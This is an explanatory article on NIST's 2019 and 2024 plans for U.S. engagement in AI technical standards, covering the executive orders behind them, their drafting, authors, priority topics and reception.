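# NIST's 2019 and 2024 plans for U.S. engagement in AI standards

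## How AI standards are made and what the two presidents ordered

In August 2019 and July 2024, the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published plans for how the United States should take part in writing technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump ordered the first plan and President Joe Biden the second. NIST is a measurement and research agency within the Department of Commerce. It does not regulate AI companies, and neither plan is binding on them.

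A technical standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Its drafters must have reached consensus on it, and a recognized body must have approved it. NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) and *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) both take this definition from a 2004 vocabulary guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

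The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out the government's policy on standards in Circular A-119. OMB (2016) says a standard can include definitions of terms, test methods, data formats and management practices, but it excludes institutional codes of ethics. A company's own list of AI principles is therefore not a technical standard.

Horizontal standards, such as a common vocabulary for AI, apply across sectors. Vertical standards serve one sector, such as healthcare or transportation. Committees that write horizontal standards often set up formal liaisons with sector committees, partly to settle who covers what.

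### From research to adoption

Standards development organizations (SDOs) are usually private bodies in which experts from companies, universities, governments and other groups write and approve standards. The main international committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which ISO and IEC set up in October 2017. One of its early projects was ISO/IEC 22989, a horizontal standard on AI concepts and terminology.

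Before a committee meets to work on a standard, researchers usually run studies and pilot experiments to find out what is worth standardizing. NIST said in 2024 that a committee working on newer AI vocabulary could draw on academic papers, joint work by the United States and the European Union, and work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

A committee then drafts the standard. In August 2019, ISO/IEC 22989 was still a working draft that defined artificial intelligence as the "capability of a system to acquire, process, and apply knowledge". Committee members comment on such drafts, object and revise until they reach consensus. OMB defines consensus as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity, so a standard may go forward despite a participant's objection. OMB expects that interested parties can join the process, that no single interest dominates, that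 members see one another's objections, and that anyone with a procedural complaint can appeal.

ISO/IEC (2022) published the finished terminology standard in July of that year, almost three years after NIST had listed it as a working draft. It became a British Standard in September 2022 and a European Standard in June 2023, according to the opening pages of the British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2022).

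A standard formally adopted in this way may still go unused. Organizations that want to apply it may first need datasets, benchmarks, sample implementations or guidance, and some will want conformity assessment, a check that a product or organization meets the standard. Most SDOs do not track what happens after publication. They may know how many copies they sold and which countries adopted the text, but NIST calls these "at best loose proxies" for use.

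### Who leads the work

Hundreds of standards developing organizations are based in the United States, and most are private. Federal employees sit on their committees alongside people from industry, universities and consumer groups. NIST describes the federal government as "simply one of many stakeholders and participants".

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. Agencies must also consult those bodies, and must help draft standards when doing so serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. An agency may choose another standard if the law requires it or if the consensus standard would be impractical, but its head must then explain the choice to the Office of Management and Budget, which reports the explanations to Congress each year.

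In Circular A-119, OMB turned these duties into instructions for agencies. They are to avoid "government-unique" standards, which the government writes for its own use, when a suitable consensus standard exists. The exception for impractical cases is broad, since it covers any standard that would be ineffective for the agency's purpose or less useful than an alternative. If a private body is about to finish a suitable standard, the agency should join or at least follow that work instead of starting its own. OMB intends the policy to save the government the cost of writing standards, reduce what it pays for goods, promote trade and growth, and give it the benefit of private expertise.

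Agency representatives should take part on an equal basis with other members. They may chair committees if chosen, and may vote at each stage unless the law or their own agency forbids it. They should avoid undue influence and the appearance of it. Their participation does not commit the agency to the outcome. OMB lets agencies support the work with grants, membership fees, travel money and staff time, and tells them to give it adequate priority in their budgets.

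NIST, founded in 1901, coordinates the government's standards work with that of the private sector. According to the reference website StandardsPortal, it has no control or oversight over other agencies' standards work. It advises them, and its experts contribute technical material to standards development organizations (SDOs). NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) ran the drafting of both AI plans. ITL could recommend that other agencies, such as the State Department or the National Science Foundation, act on AI standards, but it could not require them to.

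Governments elsewhere play a larger part in standards work. In 2019 NIST wrote that some manage it centrally and use it to support domestic industry, sometimes at the expense of open competition. In 2024 it wrote that the European Union and China rely less on the private sector than the United States does. It described top-down systems in which a government may tell stakeholders to develop particular standards, pay for national delegations and host meetings. Such governments, in its view, have more leverage to use standards for competition and geopolitical influence. NIST is describing its own country's rivals, and a European or Chinese official might describe these systems differently.

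The European arrangement is only partly governmental. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is an association of the national standards bodies of 34 countries. In 2020, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, set up a joint AI committee. The European Commission then chose ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and asked the committee to write standards on them by April 2025 to support the EU's AI Act.

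The larger difference is in legal effect. A "harmonized" European standard carries a presumption of conformity, which means that a company following it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may prove compliance in another way, but NIST describes the standard as the recommended route. NIST adds that such standards are part of EU law under a 2016 European Court of Justice ruling. It also warns that outsiders, including Americans, sometimes have only limited access to the European committees.

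SC 42 matters to the United States partly because the European committee adopts international standards where it can. A text that Americans help write in SC 42 may later become a European standard, as the terminology standard did. World trade rules also favor international standards. OMB reminds agencies that World Trade Organization members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, except where those would be ineffective or inappropriate.

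### When to write a standard, and what AI standards are about

NIST described the same timing problem in both plans. If a committee starts before researchers understand a technology well enough, the standard rests on weak science. Companies will probably ignore it, and if a government makes it mandatory, it may block better methods. If the committee finishes too late, the leading firms have already built their products and infrastructure around something else, which the standard cannot displace.

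The terminology standard shows how quickly the second danger can arise. Two years after the standard was published, NIST listed several newer concepts that still needed agreed terms: generative AI models, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws) and model openness. By then, SC 42 had begun work on an amendment.

In 2019 NIST was fairly confident that SDOs could adapt. It recommended reviewing standards regularly, and observed that competition among SDOs in fields such as cloud computing had pushed them to streamline their procedures. In 2024 it acknowledged that existing processes "may well struggle to keep up" with AI. It suggested guidelines and technical reports as a partial solution, because committees can produce these faster and build standards on them later. However, such documents prescribe less and usually reflect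 less consensus. NIST also had no settled test for when a subject is ready for standardization, and wrote that the field needed more thought on how to judge this rigorously.

AI systems can often work without common standards, unlike telephones, which need a shared protocol to connect. Standards for AI have therefore tended to follow the technology, a role that NIST calls "trailing edge". They help people agree on terms for existing systems, compare the performance of those systems, and set norms for the organizations that build and use them. NIST noted that some interfaces might yet need standards, such as dataset formats and plugins that work across language models.

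Many of the resulting documents cover how organizations act more than how software is designed. For instance, ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in 2023, is a standard for management systems. NIST calls such standards sociotechnical because they deal with how AI systems, people and institutions affect one another.

By August 2019, SC 42 had published three documents, all about big data. By June 2024, it had published 28 and had another 33 in progress, but by NIST's count only three of the published projects and four of the unfinished ones focused on measurement. None covered how to monitor the effects of a deployed AI system on society. This is a serious gap because a standard for managing risks gives limited assurance if nobody has agreed on how to measure them.

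### The two orders

President Trump issued *Executive Order 13859* in 2019 to maintain American leadership in AI. He wanted the United States to drive the development of technical standards so that new AI industries could form and existing industries could adopt the technology. Under the order, standards should also minimize vulnerability to attack and reflect federal priorities for innovation, trust and public confidence. The United States should develop international standards to promote and protect those priorities.

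President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) came more than four years later. It is a much longer document on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, and the instruction on standards takes up a small part of its section on American leadership abroad. The instruction's stated purpose is "to advance responsible global technical standards" outside military and intelligence areas. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the U.S. Code notes on CustomsMobile, but NIST had already published its plan.

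| | Executive Order 13859, section 6(d) | Executive Order 14110, section 11(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 11, 2019 | October 30, 2023 |
| Official in charge | Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST | Secretary of Commerce, in coordination with the Secretary of State and other agency heads |
| Subject of the plan | Federal engagement in developing technical standards and related tools | Global engagement on promoting and developing AI standards |
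| Time allowed | 180 days | 270 days |
| Contents | Required: federal priority needs for standards; SDOs that agencies should seek to join; opportunities for and challenges to U.S. leadership | Suggested: terminology; handling of data; trustworthiness, verification and assurance; risk management |
| Guiding documents | OMB Circular A-119 | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; the national standards strategy |
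| Follow-up | None specified | Report to the President within 180 days of the plan |

In a 2019 order, the Trump administration asked which standards organizations federal agencies should join "with the goal of establishing or supporting United States technical leadership roles". NIST was to lead the drafting of the plan and consult the private sector, universities and non-governmental groups. The plan had to be consistent with Circular A-119, so the order left the private sector in the lead on standards work, even as the administration asked agencies to seek more influence.

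The Biden administration told the Secretary of Commerce to prepare a coordinated effort with allies, partners and standards development organizations (SDOs) to develop consensus standards and put them into practice. It listed four subjects that the plan "may include", so the drafters were free to choose others, but they had to follow two documents written after 2019.

In its 2024 plan, NIST had to reconcile a framework about reducing harm with a strategy that is largely about trade and technological strength. The framework is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023, voluntary guidance that helps organizations consider trustworthiness when they design, develop, use and evaluate AI. The strategy is the United States Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology, also from 2023. As NIST summarizes it, the strategy commits the government to support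 international standards work led by the private sector, to open global markets, help products work together and strengthen U.S. competitiveness. It also restates the traditional principles of international standards work, including openness, impartiality and the participation of low- and middle-income countries.

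## The 2019 plan and its authors

President Trump's order gave NIST until August 10, 2019, to write a plan for federal work on AI standards. On May 1, NIST published a request for information (RFI), a notice inviting public comments, with 18 questions in three groups. Eight questions covered the standards and tools that existed, were in development or were still needed. Four were about where the United States led or lagged in standards work and how it could do better. The last six concerned the government's role, including whether its practice of letting the private sector lead was adequate for AI.

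On May 30, NIST held a workshop at its campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland. About 215 people attended in person and another 210 by webcast. Staff had prepared NIST's *Draft Outline for the AI Standards Federal Engagement Plan* (2019) and wanted participants to annotate it. According to an attendee's report for the National Information Standards Organization (NISO, 2019), NIST also presented a framework that divided AI into six stages: data collection and processing, the model, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, and decision or prediction. The opening panel and the morning working groups discussed whether these stages were a useful way to think about standards. In the final plan, NIST sorted standards by subject instead.

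The RFI was due to close the day after the workshop, but NIST extended the deadline to June 10 because several interested parties had trouble meeting it. In *NIST AI Activities*, a set of slides dated June 4, Romine (2019) counted at least 34 responses, and the final total was 97. Under Romine's timetable, NIST would send a draft to federal agencies on June 19, leaving nine days after the RFI closed to take in the late comments.

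NIST published the draft on July 2, with the executive summary still to come, and accepted comments until July 19. More than 40 organizations responded, according to NIST's *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*. NIST's *Public Comments* (2019) lists 43 submissions. Most came from companies and trade associations, but the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration also commented. NIST submitted the final plan on August 9, a day before the deadline.

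Some of these comments changed the text. In a joint submission, the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) proposed a sentence saying that standards should help AI systems work robustly, securely and safely throughout their life cycles, and NIST adopted it word for word. Microsoft (2019) asked NIST to leave legal and ethical questions to specialists in those fields, and to show that usable standards for governing information technology already existed. Both points are in the final plan.

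### The authors and other officials

NIST's publication record lists four authors: Elham Tabassi, Lisa Carnahan, Michael Hogan and Matthew Heyman. Tabassi was acting chief of staff of ITL, the laboratory that ran the drafting. She was the contact for the RFI and opened the workshop. The record does not give job titles for the other three or show who wrote which parts.

Walter Copan, the director of NIST and under secretary of commerce for standards and technology, gave the workshop's opening remarks and spoke for the agency when it released the draft and the final plan. Chuck Romine, the director of ITL, introduced the opening panel. Neither is listed as an author.

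Lynne Parker was assistant director for AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). She spoke on the workshop's opening panel alongside representatives of Microsoft, Nvidia and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In her June slides, *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2019), Parker described NIST as the leader of the standards work and did not mention having any role in the drafting.

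Parker's office, OSTP, could contribute through the Machine Learning and AI Subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across agencies. NIST consulted the subcommittee while drafting the plan. Romine listed OSTP, NIST and the Department of Energy as the subcommittee's chairs but did not name the individuals. NIST credited discussions among the subcommittee's members for some of the plan's text on standards-related tools. Parker may have taken part in those discussions or in the agencies' review of the draft, but her only documented role is as a workshop panelist.

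### The nine focus areas

NIST's central argument in the plan is that a country can lose out by staying away from standards work. It warned that if the United States was not suitably involved, AI standards could exclude U.S. companies and federal agencies from markets or put them at a disadvantage, and American technology could become less innovative and competitive over time. NIST considered federal involvement necessary, but said companies and universities would also have to take part and lead. The argument is plausible, but NIST gave no example of an AI standard that had already harmed an American company.

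NIST then identified nine areas where AI needs standards. For each area, it recorded whether approved standards were available and whether others were in development or still needed. It based these entries on the RFI, the workshop, comments on the draft and discussions with agencies.

| Focus area | Some standards available | More in development or needed | NIST's view of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
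| Concepts and terminology | Yes | Yes | More ready |
| Data and knowledge | Yes | Yes | More ready (data) |
| Human interaction | Yes | Yes | More ready |
| Metrics | Yes | Yes | More ready |
| Networking | Yes | Yes | More ready |
| Performance testing and reporting methodology | Yes | Yes | More ready |
| Safety | Yes | Yes | Early stage |
| Risk management | Yes | Yes | Early stage |
| Trustworthiness | No | Yes | Early stage for some aspects, such as explainability and security |

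Trustworthiness was the only area with no standards available. NIST used the term for accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security, so this area overlaps with the separate area of safety. NIST thought standards for particular sectors were relatively ready. It recommended more research first for the early-stage areas.

The table makes AI standardization look more advanced than it was. NIST's example for risk management was a standard on information security, and its example for networking was a guide to wireless communication for vehicles. Neither is specific to AI. Clouse (2019), commenting on the draft, warned that the label "Available" could mislead readers into thinking further work was a low priority, and suggested "Analogous Standards Available?" or "Related Standards Available?" instead. NIST kept its label, but added a note that existing standards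 in every area would probably need revision and expansion.

NIST had more serious doubts about ethics standards. The people it consulted broadly agreed that AI standards must account for societal and ethical considerations, but NIST wrote that it was not clear how to do this, or whether there was enough scientific and technical basis to write such provisions. It put ethics in a second table, for "non-technical" standards, along with governance and privacy, and found no ethics standards available.

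NIST found some agreement on three points: standards for handling personal information should cover privacy, standards should support safe and secure systems throughout their use, and the weight a standard gives to ethics should depend closely on the risk to people. The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity objected to the last point because it might suggest that some AI systems need little or no ethical consideration. NIST kept it and specified that the type, likelihood and consequences of a risk matter as well as its degree.

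The same three organizations wanted NIST to acknowledge that experts were already working on ethics standards. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had begun a series of such projects in 2016, and NIST's appendix lists 15 of them, on subjects such as algorithmic bias and transparency. These projects show that some experts thought ethics standards were worth attempting, but the work was unfinished in 2019 and could not yet resolve NIST's doubts.

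The order also covered tools that support standards. NIST listed several kinds, including data sets, metrics, benchmarks, testbeds and tools for auditing. Such a tool can become a standard. In one of NIST's examples, it had developed test methods for emergency response robots so that buyers could compare models, and a committee of the standards organization ASTM International was turning those methods into standards. NIST noted that each of its existing programs of this kind served a single field, and that AI needed tests in many more.

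### How an agency should choose

NIST wanted agencies to prioritize standards efforts that meet five criteria. An effort should reach decisions by consensus and include a wide range of people, including ethicists, economists and lawyers. It should operate openly under clear rules. It should use whichever route suits the subject, whether a formal standards body, an industry consortium or an open-source project. The resulting standard should be useful worldwide and not act as a trade barrier or lock users into one product.

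NIST also listed 11 desirable characteristics of the standards themselves. For instance, it preferred standards that set a required level of performance over those that prescribe a design, because developers can meet a performance standard in different ways. Some of the other characteristics give agencies little help. NIST gave priority to both cross-sector and sector-specific standards, which together cover almost all standards.

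An agency that has found a suitable effort can choose among four levels of engagement:

- **Monitoring:** following the work as it develops.
- **Participating:** commenting on drafts and making other contributions, perhaps as a committee observer.
- **Influencing:** building relationships with the main companies and international participants, and using expertise and discussion to affect the result.
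- **Leading:** convening the group, editing the standard, acting as liaison between groups or serving in an SDO's management.

NIST also gave agencies five practical steps:

1. Identify how AI could further the agency's mission.
2. Learn the laws, policies and resources that apply to federal standards work.
3. Survey existing standards and tools, and look for gaps.
4. Use suitable standards where they exist.
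5. Where they do not exist or fall short, help develop them. This includes coordinating with other agencies, choosing a level of engagement, applying the five tests and training staff.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can serve as a hypothetical example. In 2019 it was considering how to regulate medical software that changes as it learns from use, so it would first define what it needs from standards for that task. It would then check the federal rules on standards, chiefly OMB Circular A-119. In its survey, it would find that the IEEE was developing terminology for evaluating the performance and safety of AI medical devices, and that the Consumer Technology Association was working on trustworthiness in health care. It might be able to use an existing standard for information security.

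For the remaining gaps, the FDA could first consult the health technology office in its department. It would then apply the five tests to the IEEE project and decide how involved to be. It could monitor the project by reading drafts, participate by commenting on them, seek influence by working directly with device makers and foreign experts, or lead by offering a staff member as editor. NIST's steps would help the FDA set out these options, but NIST gave no criteria for choosing among them.

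### The four recommendations

NIST recommended that the government commit to "deeper, consistent, long-term engagement" in AI standards. It divided this commitment into four recommendations and 18 actions, and suggested lead agencies for ten of the actions. It assigned another action, appointing a federal AI standards coordinator, to the Machine Learning and AI Subcommittee.

| Recommendation | Actions with a named body | Actions for agencies in general |
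|---|---|---|
| Improve knowledge, leadership and coordination | Appoint a standards coordinator (the subcommittee); reinforce federal policy on standards (Office of Management and Budget); train staff and create a career path (Commerce, Office of Personnel Management) | Make maximum use of existing standards; stay flexible when choosing standards for regulation or purchasing |
| Promote research on trustworthiness | Do the research that sound standards require (Commerce, National Science Foundation, research funders); develop metrics and data sets (Commerce, research funders); study risk management (research funders); identify further research needs (Commerce, research funders) | None |
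| Expand public-private partnerships | Encourage benchmarking (Commerce); study how ethics relates to standards (National Science Foundation, Commerce) | Take part in more standards work; advance open-source and other new models; open up more government data; support challenge problems and testbeds |
| Engage internationally | Exchange information with like-minded countries (Commerce, State, Justice); track foreign strategies (Commerce, State, Justice) | Promote U.S. priorities in standards work around the world |

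NIST leads the Commerce Department's share of this work, so it was responsible for carrying out many of its own suggestions. The coordinator would gather information on agencies' needs and plans, identify priorities and judge whether current standards work was meeting the government's needs.

NIST was more assertive in its draft, which recommended that the government "lead" both new collaborative models and benchmarking. The final plan recommended that it "advance" the collaborative models and "spur" benchmarking. Microsoft had argued that industry should lead most open-source projects. The draft also suggested the General Services Administration, the Defense Department and NIST as leads on flexibility in regulation and purchasing, but the final plan names no lead for that action.

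### Why NIST named no preferred organizations

The executive order had called for NIST to identify which SDOs federal agencies should join. NIST wrote that the final plan "intentionally does not single out any individual SDO for priority attention". An appendix lists AI projects at ISO and IEC, the IEEE, ASTM International and several other bodies, but only as examples. NIST urged agencies to participate more in "targeted venues" without naming any, and that action has no lead agency.

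The sentence in which NIST declines to single out an SDO does not appear in the main text of the July draft. NIST added it after Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2019) asked NIST to name the venues that deserved priority, or at least to provide a timeframe or process for selecting them.

The first of NIST's two reasons for its decision was that federal policy lets each agency decide which standards work to join, according to its own needs. A list of suggestions would have left agencies just as free to decide, so this would be a good reason only to avoid issuing binding instructions. NIST was willing to make non-binding suggestions of lead agencies for ten actions. The order's drafters also evidently saw no conflict between following Circular A-119 and identifying SDOs, since the order called for the plan to do both.

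NIST's other reason was that AI was moving fast, with both new and established organizations starting standards projects. IEEE (2019) provides some evidence for this, telling NIST on July 19 that it had approved seven more relevant projects since May 28. But IEEE and SC 42 were already obvious candidates for federal attention. A list of projects may go out of date within months, but a short list of organizations would probably last longer, and NIST could also have dated it and promised to revise it.

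NIST's five tests partly meet CSET's request for a selection process, but NIST set no timeframe and did not apply the tests to any organization. NIST's 2022 progress report, *A Report to Congress*, includes the identification of SDOs to join among the subjects that the plan "addresses". The plan addresses this only by listing organizations and explaining why it does not choose among them.

### Reception

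The Trump administration presented the plan as progress on its national AI strategy. Michael Kratsios, the U.S. chief technology officer, said in NIST's release that federal guidance on standards would ensure AI benefits the American people. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standards work in the United States, published a neutral summary. ANSI noted that it had sent NIST a coordinated response on behalf of its members, and that the plan mentioned both SC 42 and standards published by ANSI members.

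In *NIST's Plan for Federal AI Standards Points to Industry Involvement* (2019), the law firm Wiley Rein called industry engagement a centerpiece of the plan and expected individual agencies to drive standards in their own sectors. It predicted that the government would become more active in bodies such as ISO and the IEEE, and advised companies to prepare for requests for technical help. The firm also thought that standards on explainability, safety and bias could later form the basis of regulation.

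Inside Privacy (2019), a legal blog, was less impressed by the plan's guidance, writing that NIST "refrains from making specific recommendations to agencies." That is slightly overstated, given the suggested leads, but NIST did not recommend specific standards bodies to join. In the trade press, *The US government wants to set standards in AI* (Smolaks, 2019) described the plan as part of a race with China, although the plan did not name China.

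The most substantial criticism came from CSET, which welcomed the draft but argued that companies might neglect safety standards because they were under pressure to get products to market and the underlying science was weak. It pointed out that early industry efforts, such as the MLPerf benchmarks, had concentrated on training performance and compatibility between systems. CSET wanted NIST to direct federal effort toward the areas that industry was likely to neglect, and to propose a national AI testbed where researchers could share sensitive data and models securely. In the final version, NIST recommended research on trustworthiness and support for testbeds in general, but it did not propose a national testbed or tell agencies to concentrate on work that companies would otherwise leave undone.

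## The 2024 plan and its authors

President Biden's order gave the Commerce Department until July 26, 2024, to produce a plan. In December 2023, NIST published a request for information (RFI) covering several of its tasks under the order. The RFI closed in February, according to Tabassi's (2024) timeline in *AI Innovation Lab*. More than 65 responses dealt with AI standards. NIST also held listening sessions with U.S. and foreign officials, businesses, academics and civil society groups.

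The State Department, the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), other parts of the Commerce Department and several other agencies contributed to the plan. NIST released a draft on April 29, 2024, along with three others on generative AI risks, secure software and synthetic content. *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* (Miller, 2024) quoted Helen Toner of CSET, who called NIST "notoriously underfunded, understaffed" and considered producing the drafts in six months "really quite heroic."

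A notice in the Federal Register (2024) gave the public until June 2 to comment, and NIST received 57 comments on the standards plan. Most of the comments on NIST's list arrived between May 28 and June 3. Commenters included companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, trade associations, the RAND Corporation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and the attorney general of Tennessee with 13 other states. Two AI safety organizations, Control AI and Conjecture, also commented.

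NIST also discussed the draft with the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 organizations it had brought together to work on AI measurement and safety. NIST's editorial review board approved the final text on July 25, and the agency published the plan on July 26, the deadline.

### The authors

NIST's publication record lists Jesse Dunietz, Elham Tabassi, Mark Latonero and Kamie Roberts as authors. Tabassi is the only one who also worked on the 2019 plan. By June 2024 she was NIST's chief AI advisor and chief technology officer of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new unit within NIST for testing advanced models and studying their safety. NIST's 2025 edition of the plan lists the other three authors but not her.

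Dunietz is a computer scientist who led international engagement and standards work for NIST's AI Innovation Lab, the part of ITL that served as the plan's contact point. According to the OECD profile *Jesse Dunietz*, he had earlier led the State Department's international work on AI and human rights. That experience may help explain the plan's attention to human rights, though the State Department also contributed directly.

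Latonero was the AI Safety Institute's head of international engagement, as NIST announced in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024) reported the appointment on April 16, less than two weeks before the draft came out, and said he came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Roberts was associate director of ITL's Office of Government and Industrial Liaison, as an April 2024 organization chart from NIST (2024) shows. She also manages the AI Safety Institute Consortium, according to her NIST staff page, *Kamie Roberts*.

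### The four outcomes

NIST built the plan around four results that it wanted from American engagement in AI standards.

NIST argued that organizations will adopt a voluntary standard when it is clear, practical and based on science and experience. Potential users also need to see it as neutral between countries and products, and unlikely to hold back innovation or cause intellectual property problems. Horizontal standards should meet most sectors' needs with little adaptation.

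NIST wanted standards to reflect diverse needs around the world by suiting organizations of different sizes, specifying results instead of designs, accounting for the people who use AI systems, and responding to societal concerns. It suggested that committees start a project by studying the needs of those affected, as product designers do. They could then judge the finished standard against those needs.

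**An open, transparent and consensus-driven process.** NIST defended the American model, in which the private sector leads standards work. It argued that open processes produce standards that are technically sound, independent and responsive to shared needs. It also said that governments that want to require a standard should use an international one where possible, because doing so makes it easier to sell the same product in several markets.

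NIST also argued that work on AI standards can strengthen international relationships. Experts who know one another can exchange information outside formal meetings and reach agreement more easily. NIST added that people who compare their countries' AI frameworks may go on to form business or diplomatic ties, but it gave no examples. This is the least developed part of its case.

### Human rights and lower-income countries

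NIST acknowledged that countries differ over which societal concerns belong in a standard, so it started from agreements that governments and companies have already accepted, including human rights instruments. A text box in the plan cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN's principles on business and human rights. It also cites two documents from standards bodies: ISO's guidance on social responsibility and the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, whose first principle is that autonomous systems should not infringe on human rights.

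The box also refers to the U.S. Department of State's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), which the department published the day before the plan. The guide shows how to use NIST's AI RMF together with human rights law. The department argued that human rights offer a universally applicable basis for judging the effects of AI, but that people who work in AI do not always know them well. The guide's examples of harm range from unintended bias to deliberate mass surveillance and censorship.

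Existing agreements can give a committee a common starting point, but they leave most of the technical work undone. For instance, members who all accept a right to privacy must still decide how to test whether a model reveals personal data, and how much leakage is too much. NIST left it to participants to raise their commitments in committee. None of the 14 topics it ranked is specifically about human rights, although testing for bias is closely related.

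A second text box concerns low- and middle-income countries. NIST wrote that these countries may gain a great deal from AI, for example through better farming practices and stronger health systems, but may also be especially vulnerable to disrupted labor markets and AI-enabled cybercrime. Standards may overlook these priorities if the countries' representatives do not take a meaningful part in the committees that write them.

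NIST therefore recommended translating important documents, finding ways to widen access to paid standards, and funding training for participants from these countries. It also proposed a worldwide network of AI standards experts, with many members from these countries. These measures address barriers to participation, but NIST did not estimate their cost.

### How NIST ranked the topics

NIST sorted topics into three tiers according to how far they met four criteria:

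1. Experts and others have identified a well-defined and widely recognized need for an international standard.
2. Global involvement can make the standard faster, better, more relevant or more widely used.
3. Delivering it promptly would greatly increase its impact, for example because other standards depend on it.
4. The necessary scientific work exists, or researchers can build on what there is.

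NIST applied these criteria by judgment, without scoring the topics, weighting the criteria or showing how well each topic met each criterion. Outsiders can therefore see NIST's stated reasons for placing a topic in a tier but cannot check the ranking. NIST expected to revisit the tiers as needs and knowledge changed.

Even so, Toner found the tiers particularly useful. She told Miller that people had called for American leadership on AI standards for years without making clear what they wanted to standardize.

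The top tier contains eight topics that NIST considered urgent and ready. To qualify, a topic needed a strong scientific basis in only one part, and NIST identified less mature parts in most of the eight.

| Top-tier topic | Parts with a basis for standards | Parts needing more work |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology and taxonomy | Terms for newer concepts, such as fine-tuning and model openness | None named |
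| Measurement methods and metrics | General testing methods; tests for bias | Red-teaming; tests of effects on people; some safety tests |
| Origins of digital content | Recording metadata about a file's history | Watermarking; detection of synthetic content |
| Risk-based management | Updating existing frameworks and standards | How an organization sets and applies its risk tolerance |
| Security and privacy | Defenses against threats specific to AI | None named |
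| Transparency among developers, deployers and users | Model cards, data cards and lists of software components | Ways for users to report problems back to developers |
| Training data practices | Data quality, formats and handling of changes | None named |
| Incident response and recovery | Defining, identifying and sharing incidents | Plans for different kinds of incident; fit with sector rules |

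The middle tier has three topics that NIST considered necessary but not yet ready. Researchers needed to learn more about how to measure the energy and other resources that AI models consume. Conformity assessment had to wait for standards, because an assessor cannot check whether a company meets a standard that does not exist yet. People must also agree on what to test and how before they can settle on shared datasets for testing.

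The bottom tier has three topics that needed significant foundational work. One is interpretability and explainability, where researchers had proposed many techniques but had not established how useful each was for a given purpose. Another is human-AI configuration, meaning how to arrange people and AI systems to make good decisions together. The last is how to measure the performance and resource use of AI hardware, which is difficult because specialized chips differ widely in design.

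The executive summary mentions two of the three bottom-tier topics but omits hardware, probably because NIST added it late. JD Supra's *The NIST Hops on the AI Bandwagon* does not include hardware in its list of the April draft's topics, and NIST may have forgotten to add it to the summary.

### An example: testing methods

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is a broad top-tier entry. NIST thought shared TEVV practices would let people discuss an AI system's capabilities and risks more rigorously. It thought they would also support performance standards, because an agreed measurement helps define when a safeguard is effective.

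NIST thought committees could begin with methods that apply to many kinds of test, such as demonstrating construct validity, or showing that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether a model can reason about patients may learn little from a high exam score if the model has memorized published exam questions. A standard could set out what evidence a tester should provide to rule out memorization. NIST also considered tests for bias and fairness relatively mature, and cited its own earlier work on them.

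NIST wanted a standard definition of red-teaming soon, but thought researchers might need to do more work before a committee could standardize how to carry it out. The same applied to measuring how AI affects people in realistic settings, how well safeguards work, and which tests are best for some risks to safety or to the integrity of information. So although the plan put testing, evaluation, verification, and validation (TEVV) in its top tier, the parts that matter most for judging whether a powerful model is dangerous were mostly not ready to standardize.

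The parts labeled ready were also less settled than the label suggests. The two documents that NIST cited as a foundation for TEVV standards in general were a forthcoming NIST publication and an early-stage SC 42 project.

### The recommended actions

NIST divided its recommendations into three groups and addressed them to everyone in the United States who works on AI standards. In text boxes, it listed 21 high-priority actions for the government and suggested lead agencies for each.

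| Group | Recommendations for all participants | Examples of government actions (suggested leads) |
|---|---|---|
| Take part in standards work and related research | Fund pre-standardization research; join projects; make horizontal standards easy for sectors to adapt; share tools; gather feedback from potential users | Direct research toward priority topics (National Science Foundation, Energy, Defense, Health and Human Services, National Institutes of Health, NIST); put staff and money into standards projects that fit agency missions (NIST, Homeland Security, FDA) |
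| Widen participation | Hold regular meetings; provide training and handbooks; budget for standards staff; help people abroad take part | Promote standards work among recipients of federal research funds (National Science Foundation, NIST); use foreign assistance to train and support participants in partner countries (State, USAID, Trade and Development Agency, International Trade Administration) |
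| Align approaches across countries | Argue for open, international standards; arrange expert exchanges; bring national frameworks together; study open-source software | Agree on principles for AI standards with allies (State, Commerce); raise standards in talks on AI policy and research (State, National Science Foundation, International Trade Administration) |

NIST suggested itself as a lead for 13 of the 21 actions, including all those on research, standards projects and domestic capacity. It suggested the State Department for 11, including all those on aligning countries' approaches.

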